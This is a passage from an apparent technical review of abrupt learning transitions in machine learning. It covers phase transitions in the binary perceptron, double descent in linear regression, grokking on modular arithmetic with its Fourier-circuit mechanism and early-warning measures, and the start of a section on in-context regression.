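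f(R) = α arccos(R)/π − T s(R)

The first term is the number of mistakes per weight, and the second lowers f at overlaps that many students share. A student tends to drift toward lower f. At α/T = 1.9, f/T starts at 0.257 when R = 0, falls to 0.058 at about R = 0.67, rises to 0.076 at about R = 0.93, and then drops to zero at R = 1. The perfect state, R = 1, has the lowest free energy whenever α/T is above 1.70. But a student that starts with random weights reaches the minimum near R = 0.67 first, and has to get over the peak near R = 0.93 to reach the perfect state.

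The climb is only 0.018 per weight, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the total height. The climb lengthens the wait by a factor of about e^18, or 60 million, for 1,000 weights, and by about 3 × 10^15 for 2,000. The dip disappears only when α/T reaches 2.08, which physicists call the spinodal, and from there the path to the teacher is all downhill. A learner with unlimited time would therefore jump from an error of 30 percent to zero at α/T = 1.70, while one that cannot climb would improve gradually to 19 percent and then jump to zero at 2.08. Both jumps are real, but where they happen depends on the learner as well as the data.

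In most models, a learner in a metastable state eventually leaves it after crossing a second threshold. But *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) describes a related problem in which the uninformative state remains stable at every temperature, so a learner that starts there never leaves.

### What the data permit and what algorithms find

Without noise, the same trap can prevent a computer from finding the weights in a reasonable time, even when the examples determine them. Barbier and colleagues studied an algorithm called generalized approximate message passing. It keeps an estimate of each weight and its uncertainty, and revises all the estimates in rounds until they agree with each other and with the examples. For very large N, a short formula predicts the overlap after each round, so the researchers could calculate exactly where the algorithm succeeds.

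The algorithm finds the teacher only above α = 1.493. Between 1.249 and 1.493, which Barbier and colleagues call the hard phase, only the teacher's weights fit the examples, but the algorithm returns a poor estimate of them. With 10,000 weights, about 12,500 examples are enough in principle to identify the teacher, but the algorithm needs about 14,900. Trying all 2^10,000 settings of the weights would work with the smaller number, but no computer could finish the search.

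Physicists had earlier found metastable states up to at least α = 1.628 and speculated that methods based on random sampling would fail below that value. Gamarnik and colleagues point out that physicists had dismissed the lower threshold as unphysical before mathematicians proved that it applies to message passing.

No one knows whether another fast algorithm could succeed inside the hard phase. Barbier and colleagues knew of none and were inclined to think that none exists. Gamarnik and colleagues are more cautious, because fast methods from linear algebra do solve some problems with the same kind of hard phase. For example, Gaussian elimination solves a set of yes-or-no equations with a planted solution. Those methods fail if the data contain even a little noise, but the perceptron problem has no noise, so this weakness does not rule out a similar method for it.

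If someone found such a method, the error at α = 1.4 would drop to zero without more data or a larger model. A better algorithm can therefore produce an abrupt gain when the data already contain the necessary information.

The jump comes with even less warning in a variant that Barbier and colleagues call the symmetric door. The teacher answers +1 if the absolute value of its weighted sum exceeds a cutoff, and −1 otherwise. With a cutoff that makes both answers equally common, the best possible error stays at the level of random guessing until α = 1 and then falls to zero. Message passing does no better than guessing up to α = 1.36 and finds the rule only above 1.566. An ordinary neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, even with considerably more examples and many more training rounds. In the original perceptron, the error has already fallen by about half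 when the jump comes, so a tester would know that the student was learning something, but not that the error was about to fall to zero.

### Continuous weights

If the weights can take any value, the jump disappears. The task is otherwise the same, with a teacher, random inputs and yes-or-no labels. Students now form a continuous space, so the entropy s(R) is based on their volume instead of their number and becomes ½ ln(1 − R²). Adding the same penalty for mistakes gives a curve with exactly one peak for every α, and this peak moves continuously toward R = 1 as α grows. The error at the peak is close to 1/α, at about 9 percent for α = 10 and 1 percent for α = 100.

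This too is an annealed calculation, but more exact work agrees with it. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that when the weights vary continuously and the training error depends smoothly on them, the error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Barbier and colleagues studied teachers in which some weights are zero and the rest follow a bell curve. The best possible error declined smoothly, and message passing achieved it at every α, so there was no hard phase.

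A student with continuous weights can always move a little closer to the teacher and make slightly fewer mistakes. But when the weights can only be +1 or −1, the smallest possible move flips a whole weight, and near the teacher that flip adds dozens of mistakes.

Discrete weights do not always lead to perfect generalization in one step, however. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* describes a perceptron with discrete weights whose output is the weighted sum of its inputs. At low temperatures, it jumps from poor to good generalization and then continues to improve.

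The rule a student has to learn can matter as much as the student's form, so knowing a model's architecture is not enough to predict whether it will learn a given skill abruptly. In an example from Haussler and colleagues, the inputs are N random yes-or-no variables, and each possible rule answers yes only if every variable on its list is yes. Suppose the true rule is always to answer yes, which corresponds to an empty list. Each example then rules out about half of the variables that could still be on the list. With a million variables, about 20 examples eliminate them all, and the worst rule that still fits the examples goes from almost always wrong to perfect. If the true rule is always to answer no, the same student with the same inputs improves slowly, along a power law.

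### From the perceptron to real networks

The perceptron shows that a learner can improve abruptly even when the scoring rule does not cause the jump. The overlap and the error both jump, so partial credit would not smooth the curve. The training error is zero both before and after the transition, because the student fits every example throughout. The logarithm of the number of students that still fit does change gradually, falling steadily toward zero as the threshold approaches. But measuring it requires counting those students, which nobody can do for a large network.

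The result is harder to apply to language models, partly because the transition happens as α, the number of examples per weight, increases. The student and teacher both have N weights, so enlarging them without adding examples lowers α and makes perfect learning less likely. The perceptron therefore cannot explain why a larger model would suddenly master a task that a smaller one could not. It is a better guide to what might happen as a model of fixed size gets more data.

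The result also depends on a teacher that some student can match exactly. Human text has no such teacher, and the same question can have several reasonable answers. Barbier and colleagues find that nearly exact recovery of the weights is typically possible only when the labels are noise-free. With noise, the error may still drop suddenly, but it would not fall to zero.

Real data also have structure, while the perceptron's inputs are random. In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) call including structured data a particularly important direction for the theory. They describe much of the link between deep learning and phase transitions as analogy. One of their examples is the change from a regime in which a network's internal features barely move during training to one in which they reorganize around the task. They write that whether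 there is a sharp transition between the two is "model dependent."

The calculations above describe either a random pick from all the students that fit or a noisy learner that has had time to settle. Neural networks are usually trained differently, by stochastic gradient descent, where the noise comes from using only a batch of examples at each step. This noise varies with the direction and with the current weights, and Huang and Deng conclude that training is generally not simple relaxation toward equilibrium. They cite work by Mori and colleagues in which the rate of escape from a metastable state depends on the logarithm of the barrier in the loss and changes as a power of the learning rate, not exponentially. The noisy perceptron's waiting times therefore don't apply directly to stochastic gradient descent.

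The most important difference between this perceptron and large networks may be the shape of the set of solutions. The perceptron jumps because the teacher is isolated, meaning that no almost-correct students near it also fit the data. Researchers have found that in networks with many more parameters than they need, good solutions are often connected by paths of low loss. This makes the perceptron's mechanism less likely in large networks, though it doesn't rule out other causes of a sudden transition. Huang and Deng note that even in networks with discrete weights, the solutions that practical algorithms find can lie in dense clusters, although most solutions are isolated.

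In their 2026 review of training and generalization, Lavie and colleagues similarly call the solvable models idealized but useful, because the models show how a learner's built-in preferences affect the number of examples it needs. Some of these models also reproduce power-law curves like those of the scaling laws, so the same theory can produce both gradual learning and sudden transitions.

Physicists have begun to look for such transitions in parts of real architectures and in grokking. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) study a small attention network that learns to copy the preceding token. They find that the network goes through a first-order transition as the amount of training data increases if it uses standard softmax attention, and changes more gradually if it uses linear attention. Their theory concerns the solutions that the data favor, but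 the jump also appeared when they trained the network with Adam, a common version of gradient descent.

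## Linear regression: what happens when parameters match examples

The perceptron's error jumps as the number of examples grows. In linear regression, changing the number of parameters alone can produce a singularity. If the data are noisy, a model's average error on new examples goes to infinity as its parameter count approaches the number of training examples, then falls as the model grows further.

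### Noise and bias

A linear regression model predicts a number by multiplying each of p input numbers, called features, by a weight and adding the products. It learns from n examples, whose labels are the true weighted sum plus random noise with variance s². The features are independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1. Least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the training examples. If p is larger than n, infinitely many sets of weights fit every label exactly, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared weights.

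Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the exact average error on new examples. The part that comes from fitting the noise is

s² p/(n − p − 1) if p is at most n − 2

s² n/(p − n − 1) if p is at least n + 2

Between those ranges, any single fit has a finite error, but some fits are so bad that the average error is infinite.

The other part is bias, the signal that the model misses. If the model has every feature that matters, the bias is zero for p up to n. Above n, the examples give information about only n of the p directions in which the weights can vary, and the minimum-norm fit leaves the weights at zero in all the others. On average, it misses a share 1 − n/p of the signal, measured as the sum of the squared true weights. For n = 100, s² = 1 and a signal of 1, the two parts are:

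| Parameters p | Error from noise | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 98 | 98 | 0 |
| 110 | 11 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With 1,000 parameters, noise adds little error, but the model misses 90 percent of the signal. A model that always predicted zero would have no error from noise and a bias of 1, so the model in the last row does no better.

### Why the peak is at p = n

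With one example and one weight, the fit divides the label by the feature. If noise shifts the label by 1 and the feature is 0.01, the weight is off by 100. With many examples and one weight, least squares divides by the sum of the squared features over all the examples. With one example and many weights, the minimum-norm fit divides by the sum of that example's squared features. These sums are rarely small, so the divisor is likely to be close to zero only when there are as many weights as examples.

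The same thing happens with larger numbers. If p is at least n, each example's contribution depends on the part of its features that no combination of the other examples can reproduce. The other n − 1 examples leave p − n + 1 directions free, so the squared length of this part is a sum of p − n + 1 squared random draws. The reciprocal of such a sum averages 1/(p − n − 1), or infinity if there are only one or two draws. Adding these averages over the n examples gives the formula for large models, and swapping the roles of examples and features gives the one for small models.

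### Removing the peak with a penalty

Each row of the table describes a different task, because the same signal is spread over more features. To test larger models on a fixed task, Belkin and colleagues take 100 features that affect the label and give the model a random selection of them. The features left out act as extra noise. Their example uses 40 training examples, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04.

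Regularization is any change to training that favors simpler solutions. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) studies ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training error. The table compares the average error on new labels without a penalty and with the best λ for each size. Its values come from the formulas in the two papers, with a standard large-matrix approximation for the last column.

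| Features used | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 0.98 |
| 38 | 26 | 0.93 |
| 40 | infinite | 0.92 |
| 42 | 25 | 0.91 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.85 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Without a penalty, the error peaks at 40 features and then falls below that of every smaller model. With the best penalty there is no peak, because the penalty adds λ to the divisors that would otherwise come close to zero. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that in this setting a larger model with the best λ is never worse on average than a smaller one. The singularity therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the model, since with 40 weights and 40 examples the average error is infinite without a penalty and 0.92 with the best one.

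The proof requires uncorrelated features with equal variance. For a different kind of data, the researchers constructed a case in which adding a second training example makes even the best-tuned ridge regression slightly worse.

More parameters also help less if someone knows in advance which features matter. Suppose the squared true weights fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, scaled to the same total signal, and features are added to the model in order of importance. By Belkin and colleagues' formula, the best model without a penalty uses 14 features and has an error of 0.12, compared with 0.67 when it uses all 100.

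### Double descent in neural networks

Statistics textbooks traditionally taught that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit the noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve past the size at which a model can fit all its training data, which they called the interpolation threshold. Test error peaked at this threshold and then fell a second time, a pattern they named double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the peak to work by Manfred Opper about three decades earlier.

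One of their experiments used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a model that computes fixed random features and, like linear regression, learns only their weights. The error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify digits at all. For a small neural network trained on 4,000 digits, the threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, because the network had to fit ten outputs per image.

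Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to the larger choice of solutions. At the threshold, there is little choice among exact fits, so the result can be erratic. A larger model has many exact fits, and training tends to find one with small weights, which usually varies more smoothly between the examples. When they fitted a curve through ten points, the size of the weights, adjusted for their number, fell from about 695 with 40 random features to 159 with 4,000.

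Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in larger image networks and in transformers trained to translate. They replaced the parameter count with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no errors. They hypothesized that test error peaks when this number is close to the number of training examples. Longer training raises effective model complexity, so it can move a network of fixed size past the peak. Adding data can move a network into the range where error peaks, and some of the translation models did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. The peaks were highest when some of the training labels were wrong, though they also appeared with clean data. The hypothesis is informal because the researchers could not predict how wide the range would be.

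According to OpenAI's *deep double descent*, a summary of this work, the peak appears when developers use neither regularization nor early stopping. In the 2020 experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues trained image networks of many widths with different regularization penalties. When each network used the penalty that suited it best, error fell almost steadily with size, but no single penalty was best for every width.

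### The threshold as a phase transition

Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, treat the threshold in linear regression as a phase transition in the training process. They let the number of examples n and the number of weights p go to infinity at a fixed ratio p/n. Below a ratio of 1, the error after long training is s²/(1 − p/n), regardless of the starting weights. Above 1, training never changes the weights in the directions that the examples do not cover, so a fraction 1 − n/p of the starting error always remains. With twice as many weights as examples, that fraction is half.

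Training also slows down near the threshold. The time the error takes to settle grows as 1/(1 − p/n)², so a model ten times closer to the threshold needs 100 times as long. Exactly at the threshold, the error keeps growing with the square root of the training time. If every step uses all the examples, the formula gives an error of about 6.6 times the noise variance after 100 units of time and 66 times after 10,000. Stopping early therefore keeps the error down even without a penalty.

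A small penalty λ limits the peak to a height proportional to 1/√λ, so a penalty 100 times weaker makes the peak ten times higher. The penalty smooths the transition much as a finite number of weights does in the perceptron. But the perceptron's error drops from one level to another, while regression error without a penalty rises toward infinity from both sides of the transition.

Simulations with up to 10,000 examples closely matched the theory. Li and Goldenfeld suggest that the theory could also help analyze grokking and how language models learn from examples in their input. But the calculations cover only linear regression, and the researchers know of no demonstration that the same laws hold near the threshold in other architectures.

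### How much language models can store

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and they suggest that regularization may be the reason. Regularization matters most when developers have to repeat a limited amount of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) kept the data fixed and used a much stronger penalty on large weights than is standard. The loss then fell steadily as parameter count grew, even for models 140 times larger than the Chinchilla rule would suggest. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that a strong penalty raises the loss when data are abundant.

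Most language models are also far from the threshold, because their training text contains much more information than they can store. To measure how much they can store, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. One sequence doesn't help predict another, so any improvement over guessing must come from memorization. The loss gives the number of bits still needed to reconstruct the data with the model's help, and subtracting this from the total gives the amount the model has stored.

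The researchers trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of sequences. The amount each model stored rose with the size of the set and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters leveled off at 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. The 3.6-bit figure is a lower bound, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average from 3.51 to only 3.83 bits per parameter.

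Morris and colleagues then trained similar models on web text, where general patterns help. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, the model's loss on new text rose. Once the text exceeded that capacity, this loss fell quickly and the model stored less about individual passages. One theory is that a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common. They call this change "grokking," though it happens as the dataset grows rather than late in a single training run.

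However, a model can generalize without first filling its memory. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, some small transformers generalized immediately even though they had more than enough capacity to memorize their arithmetic examples.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 500 tokens for each bit of storage.

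Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts, so their lower figure of 2 bits per parameter does not contradict the figure of 3.6. They generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. These attributes carry about 47 bits per person, and specifying the names adds about 3 more for a set of 20 million people. The full set therefore contains about a billion bits, which would fit into a model with half a billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

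The mixture of data also affects how many facts a model retains. When seven of every eight training tokens were useless text and each fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts shrank by a factor of 20. When a marker was added at the start of the useful passages, it shrank by a factor of 2.

### Double descent and new abilities

In both sets of measurements, storage grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count, with no sudden increase at any size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites another study that finds the same result and estimates that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in the Wikidata database in 100 passes.

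On a chart with few model sizes, double descent could still look like a new ability. In the example with 40 training examples, the error without a penalty falls from 25 with 42 features to 1.57 with 60. But that is still worse than always predicting zero, which gives an error of 1.04, and a penalty would have prevented the high error at 42 features. Beyond 60 features, adding more lowers the error gradually. Double descent therefore gives no reason to expect a large model to suddenly acquire a skill that every smaller model lacks.

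## Modular addition: generalization long after memorization

In grokking, a network of fixed size improves on test data because training continues long after the network has memorized its examples. This differs from the second drop in test error that can occur in linear regression as the parameter count grows.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first described generalization long after memorization in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic. Addition modulo 97 uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and starts again at 0 after 96, like the hours on a clock, so 90 + 10 = 3. Division modulo 97 reverses multiplication. 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which equals 1 modulo 97.

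### Memorizing half the table

Their best-known run used division. A transformer with about 400,000 parameters trained on a random half of the 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible problems. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn that 5 follows 4 only from the equations. It solved nearly all the training problems within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to solve nearly all of them. At the group's usual batch size of 512 problems, a million steps are about 110,000 passes over the training data.

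The delay between memorization and generalization is more remarkable than the steepness of the rise in generalization. The rise looks steep on a logarithmic time axis, but that axis compresses the stretch from 100,000 to a million steps, which is nine-tenths of the run.

The delay grew quickly as training data was reduced and shrank as data was added, until training and test accuracy rose almost together. On a task that combines permutations of five objects, networks trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table needed 40 to 50 percent more training time for each percentage point of data removed. At that rate, removing five points would make training take five to eight times as long. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and works much like the penalty in ridge regression, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. On a few tasks, networks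 did not generalize within the allotted time, even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorized the training pairs early and generalized after about 10,000 steps, each using all the training pairs.

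The finished network adds numbers by adding angles. It represents each input a as a point on a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The first layer of weights supplies the coordinates of the two inputs, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention layer and the neurons after it then multiply and combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

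sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the point at the sum of the two angles. If the two numbers add up to more than 113, the point has gone more than once around the circle, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113.

To choose an answer, the output weights give every candidate c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

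With a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the scores for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer is at the peak of all five waves, while a wrong answer near the peak of one is usually far from the peak of another. If the five waves have equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

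Nanda and colleagues checked this description by changing the network. Deleting the five frequencies from its outputs reduced its performance to chance, and deleting everything else lowered its loss by 70 percent. Networks trained from four other random seeds used the same method with different frequencies.

### Progress that the test score does not show

The researchers then reexamined the training run using two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden gain. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the outputs, so it falls as the general method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to rely on the general method instead of memorized answers.

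| Passes | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the first phase, the network memorizes the training data. In the second, it builds the circular method over 8,000 passes, while training and test loss barely change. The memorized solution still interferes with the answers to unseen pairs. In the third phase, weight decay removes the memorized solution and test loss drops.

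The hidden progress here differs from the progress that exact scoring hid in GPT-3's arithmetic. Test loss stayed flat, even though it falls with any increase in the probability of the right answer. Partial credit would not have revealed the change, because the change was not yet visible in the network's answers to new problems.

To calculate either measure, though, the researchers needed the key frequencies, which they had read off the finished network. They also tried a version that checks all 56 possible frequencies and takes the largest effect, and it gave broadly similar curves. That version works without the finished network, but only for someone who already knows that the network's method uses frequencies. Neither measure predicts when the test loss will drop.

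### Why the general method replaces memorization

A network that gets every training problem right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. It does this by increasing its logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay penalizes larger weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the outcome depends on each circuit's efficiency, meaning how large a logit it produces for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

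On this account, grokking occurs when a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit both fit the training data, and the generalizing one is more efficient but develops more slowly. The network memorizes first, then gradually shifts its weight norm to the generalizing circuit. In a simulation that replaced the circuits with two ready-made lookup tables, test loss fell late when all these conditions held. It never fell when the generalizing table was less efficient, and it fell immediately when both tables developed equally fast.

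Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. Each new example adds something to memorize, so the memorizing circuit needs a larger weight norm. The circular method already works for every pair, so the norm it needs stays the same. At some critical data size, the two circuits are equally efficient. With less data, memorizing is more efficient, and longer training should not lead to generalization.

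Varma and colleagues first trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and found that the norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of examples. It did not rise in networks that had generalized.

They also predicted that a network could lose what it had learned, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table until they solved every problem, then continued with only part of it. Below a certain amount of data, final accuracy on the omitted pairs dropped sharply to almost zero. The drop came at nearly the same amount of data for every strength of weight decay, as predicted, because stronger weight decay penalizes both circuits more without changing which is more efficient.

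In theory, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size can end up with a mixture of both circuits and intermediate test accuracy. To look for this partial grokking, or semi-grokking, the researchers trained ten seeds at each of 20 data sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended that way, including one with 83 percent accuracy. The number was small partly because the critical size varies with the seed. Some other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of passes before they generalized fully.

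These tests are good evidence because the predictions came first and described behavior that nobody had reported. But the explanation relies on weight decay, and the million-step run by Power and colleagues used none. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or another form of regularization. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slow.

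*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) gives a broader explanation. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only when they are in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data long before its weights shrink into that range. Researchers are still proposing other causes, as in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026).

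### Parameter count and the delay

Whether a network memorizes first also depends on its size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* compares the time that small transformers need to memorize random labels with the time they need to generalize on modular division. Memorizing takes much longer when the data fill more of the model's capacity. By the fitted formula, memorizing takes about 3,100 passes through the data when they fill half the capacity and 37 when they fill a tenth. The smallest models that could learn the task learned the general method before they could have memorized the data, so their generalization was not delayed. Larger models memorized first and generalized later.

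Larger models still generalize sooner. In the fitted formulas, doubling the parameter count more than halves the time to generalization, but over part of the range memorization speeds up even more. If all models train for the same number of passes, the larger ones may therefore have generalized by the end while the smaller ones have not, and a chart of finished models would show a jump with size. The paper credits Davies and colleagues with demonstrating such a case on modular division.

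The formulas also predicted that no model of any size would consistently grok for primes above about 168. This was roughly right, but the experiments found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191. They found none at 193, 197 or 199.

### Testing for a phase transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, make the stronger claim that grokking is a first-order transition, like the one in the perceptron with two-valued weights. They study two-layer networks that train with added noise until they settle, and calculate how the neurons' weights change as the amount of data increases or the noise decreases. At first, no neuron responds specifically to the feature the network has to learn. At a threshold, a second state in which a neuron has learned that feature becomes as probable as the first. A growing share of neurons then moves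 to the second state, like droplets forming in vapor.

Individual neurons therefore have two sharply different states, but the whole network's error falls over a range of noise variances. In the calculation for modular addition, it falls by about 30 percent as the variance goes from 0.227 to 0.175. In simulations with 200 networks learning a cubic polynomial, the results agreed well with the theory up to the transition.

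The theory describes networks that have finished training, so it cannot explain why generalization takes so long. Its calculation for modular addition also uses the complete addition table, so there are no unseen pairs. The theory is better evidence for a sudden change in what neurons represent than for a sudden gain on new problems.

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for a transition experimentally. Transitions are always smoothed out in finite systems, so they checked whether the change became sharper as the system grew. They used the prime as the system's size and kept the transformer the same. The first set of runs covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and trained on 15 to 80 percent of all pairs, with 50 seeds for each combination. The second covered six primes up to 397 and trained on 36 to 46 percent of pairs. Their order parameter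 compares the variance of the network's internal activity along its five strongest directions with the variance along all the others.

The researchers listed four results that would have counted against a transition:

- The curves might not have become steeper for larger primes.
- A statistic that should be equal for all sizes at the transition might have crossed at a point that kept shifting.
- The variation between seeds might have leveled off as the primes grew.
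- The shared crossing point might have disappeared in the second set of runs.

None of these happened. The curves crossed near a training share of 39 percent in the first set and, with less scatter, near 42 percent in the second. The peak variation between seeds fitted a power law much better than a curve that levels off, though each prime gave only one peak and the researchers tried only one curve of the second kind. It is still unclear whether the transition is first-order. The two largest primes showed some sign of it, but the seeds did not split into the two groups expected near a first-order transition.

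This test varies the amount of data across networks, so it does not show that a single network changes abruptly during training. Every run also stopped after at most 40,000 steps. Networks with less data take longer to generalize, so some below the boundary might have generalized with more steps. The location of the boundary depends on the setup. Nanda and colleagues trained networks with a prime of 401 that generalized immediately from only 20 percent of the pairs.

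### Small data, many passes

Grokking usually occurs only under a narrow range of conditions. In the experiments on addition modulo 113, networks trained on 60 percent or more of the pairs generalized immediately, and those trained on 10 or 20 percent did not generalize within 40,000 passes. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on five-digit addition with new random numbers at every step, training and test loss fell together. When they limited the data to 700 examples, test loss fell later than training loss.

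Even with fresh data, the loss dropped steeply several times as the network learned to produce different digits of the answer. Repeating a small dataset therefore explains the long delay between memorizing and generalizing, but it doesn't explain every sudden gain during training.

The circular method is specific to modular arithmetic, but the delay in generalization also occurs in other tasks. Liu and colleagues produced it with images, language and molecules, and also removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui found it in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023).

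Large language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, and they learn many skills at once. Varma and colleagues expect these skills to involve circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, but their explanation of the sharp change requires that there be no circuits between the memorizing and generalizing ones. Longer training may also fail to produce generalization. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer trained for a long time solved about 98 percent of familiar types of addition and subtraction problems but none of the held-out ones.

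However, repetition may become more common. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes grokking as relevant to language models because developers are running out of new high-quality text. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues that reports grokking-like behavior starting at different times in the training of larger language models.

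### Internal measures as a warning

Scores alone would have shown no sign of the circular method during the 8,000 passes in which it developed. The restricted loss would have shown it developing, but that measure is closely tied to one task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) finds that the measure works poorly even for modular subtraction, where the network also depends on frequencies outside the key set.

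Other researchers have looked for signals that do not require knowing the algorithm. Truong and colleagues measure how evenly a network's internal activity is spread over all possible directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In all ten of their runs, this number fell below about 0.61 before test accuracy reached 99 percent, by an average of 1,020 steps. Keeping the activity spread out delayed generalization by about 5,000 steps, so the measure probably tracks something that matters. But it also fell in simpler networks that never generalized, so it can give false alarms. The threshold also differed for a permutation task.

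*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) trains a network briefly on two batches of data in both orders and measures how far apart the resulting weights are. This distance rose before generalization in all 15 runs that grokked on a task with nested parentheses. On a task of translating commands into actions, it rose beforehand in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked and gave no usable warning in the other. A second measure, based on how far the weights moved along a single direction, changed before generalization on the parentheses and modular arithmetic tasks but only afterward on the command task.

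Researchers may also need to keep measuring a network's internals after it has passed its tests. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition but lost the ability later in training. The change was also visible in measures of its weights.

All these signals come from small networks whose eventual behavior the researchers could observe, so they could check what had changed beforehand. Nanda and colleagues suggest studying how small models perform a skill to decide what to measure in larger ones. This could help if a small model already has some form of the skill, but not if the skill first appears in the largest model.

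## In-context regression: how many training tasks are enough

In modular addition, the network has one rule to find. Language models train on text that contains many tasks, and they can also pick up new ones. GPT-3, for example, could often translate into another language after reading a few sample translations. This is called in-context learning, where the model adapts to examples in its input while its parameters stay the same. Small transformers can learn to do this too. In some experiments, a model of fixed size memorizes its training tasks if there are few of them but learns a general method if there are slightly more.

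### Finding a hidden rule from examples

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 pairs (x, y). Each sequence is a linear regression problem in which x has D = 8 features and y is the weighted sum w·x plus noise with variance s² = 0.25. The eight weights in w are hidden and stay the same within a sequence. The transformer predicts each y from its x and all the earlier pairs, so it has to infer the weights from those pairs.

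Before training, the researchers drew M rules at random from a bell curve. Every training sequence used one of these rules with new values of x and new noise. In the main comparison, each run used the same eight-layer model and 128 million sequences, and only M changed. The researchers then tested the models on the training rules and on newly drawn ones.

### The two ideal predictors

Each test has a best possible method. Both methods estimate w from the pairs so far and apply the estimate to the next x.

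The best method for the training rules is a memorizer that stores all M of them. It averages the stored rules, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²/(2s²))

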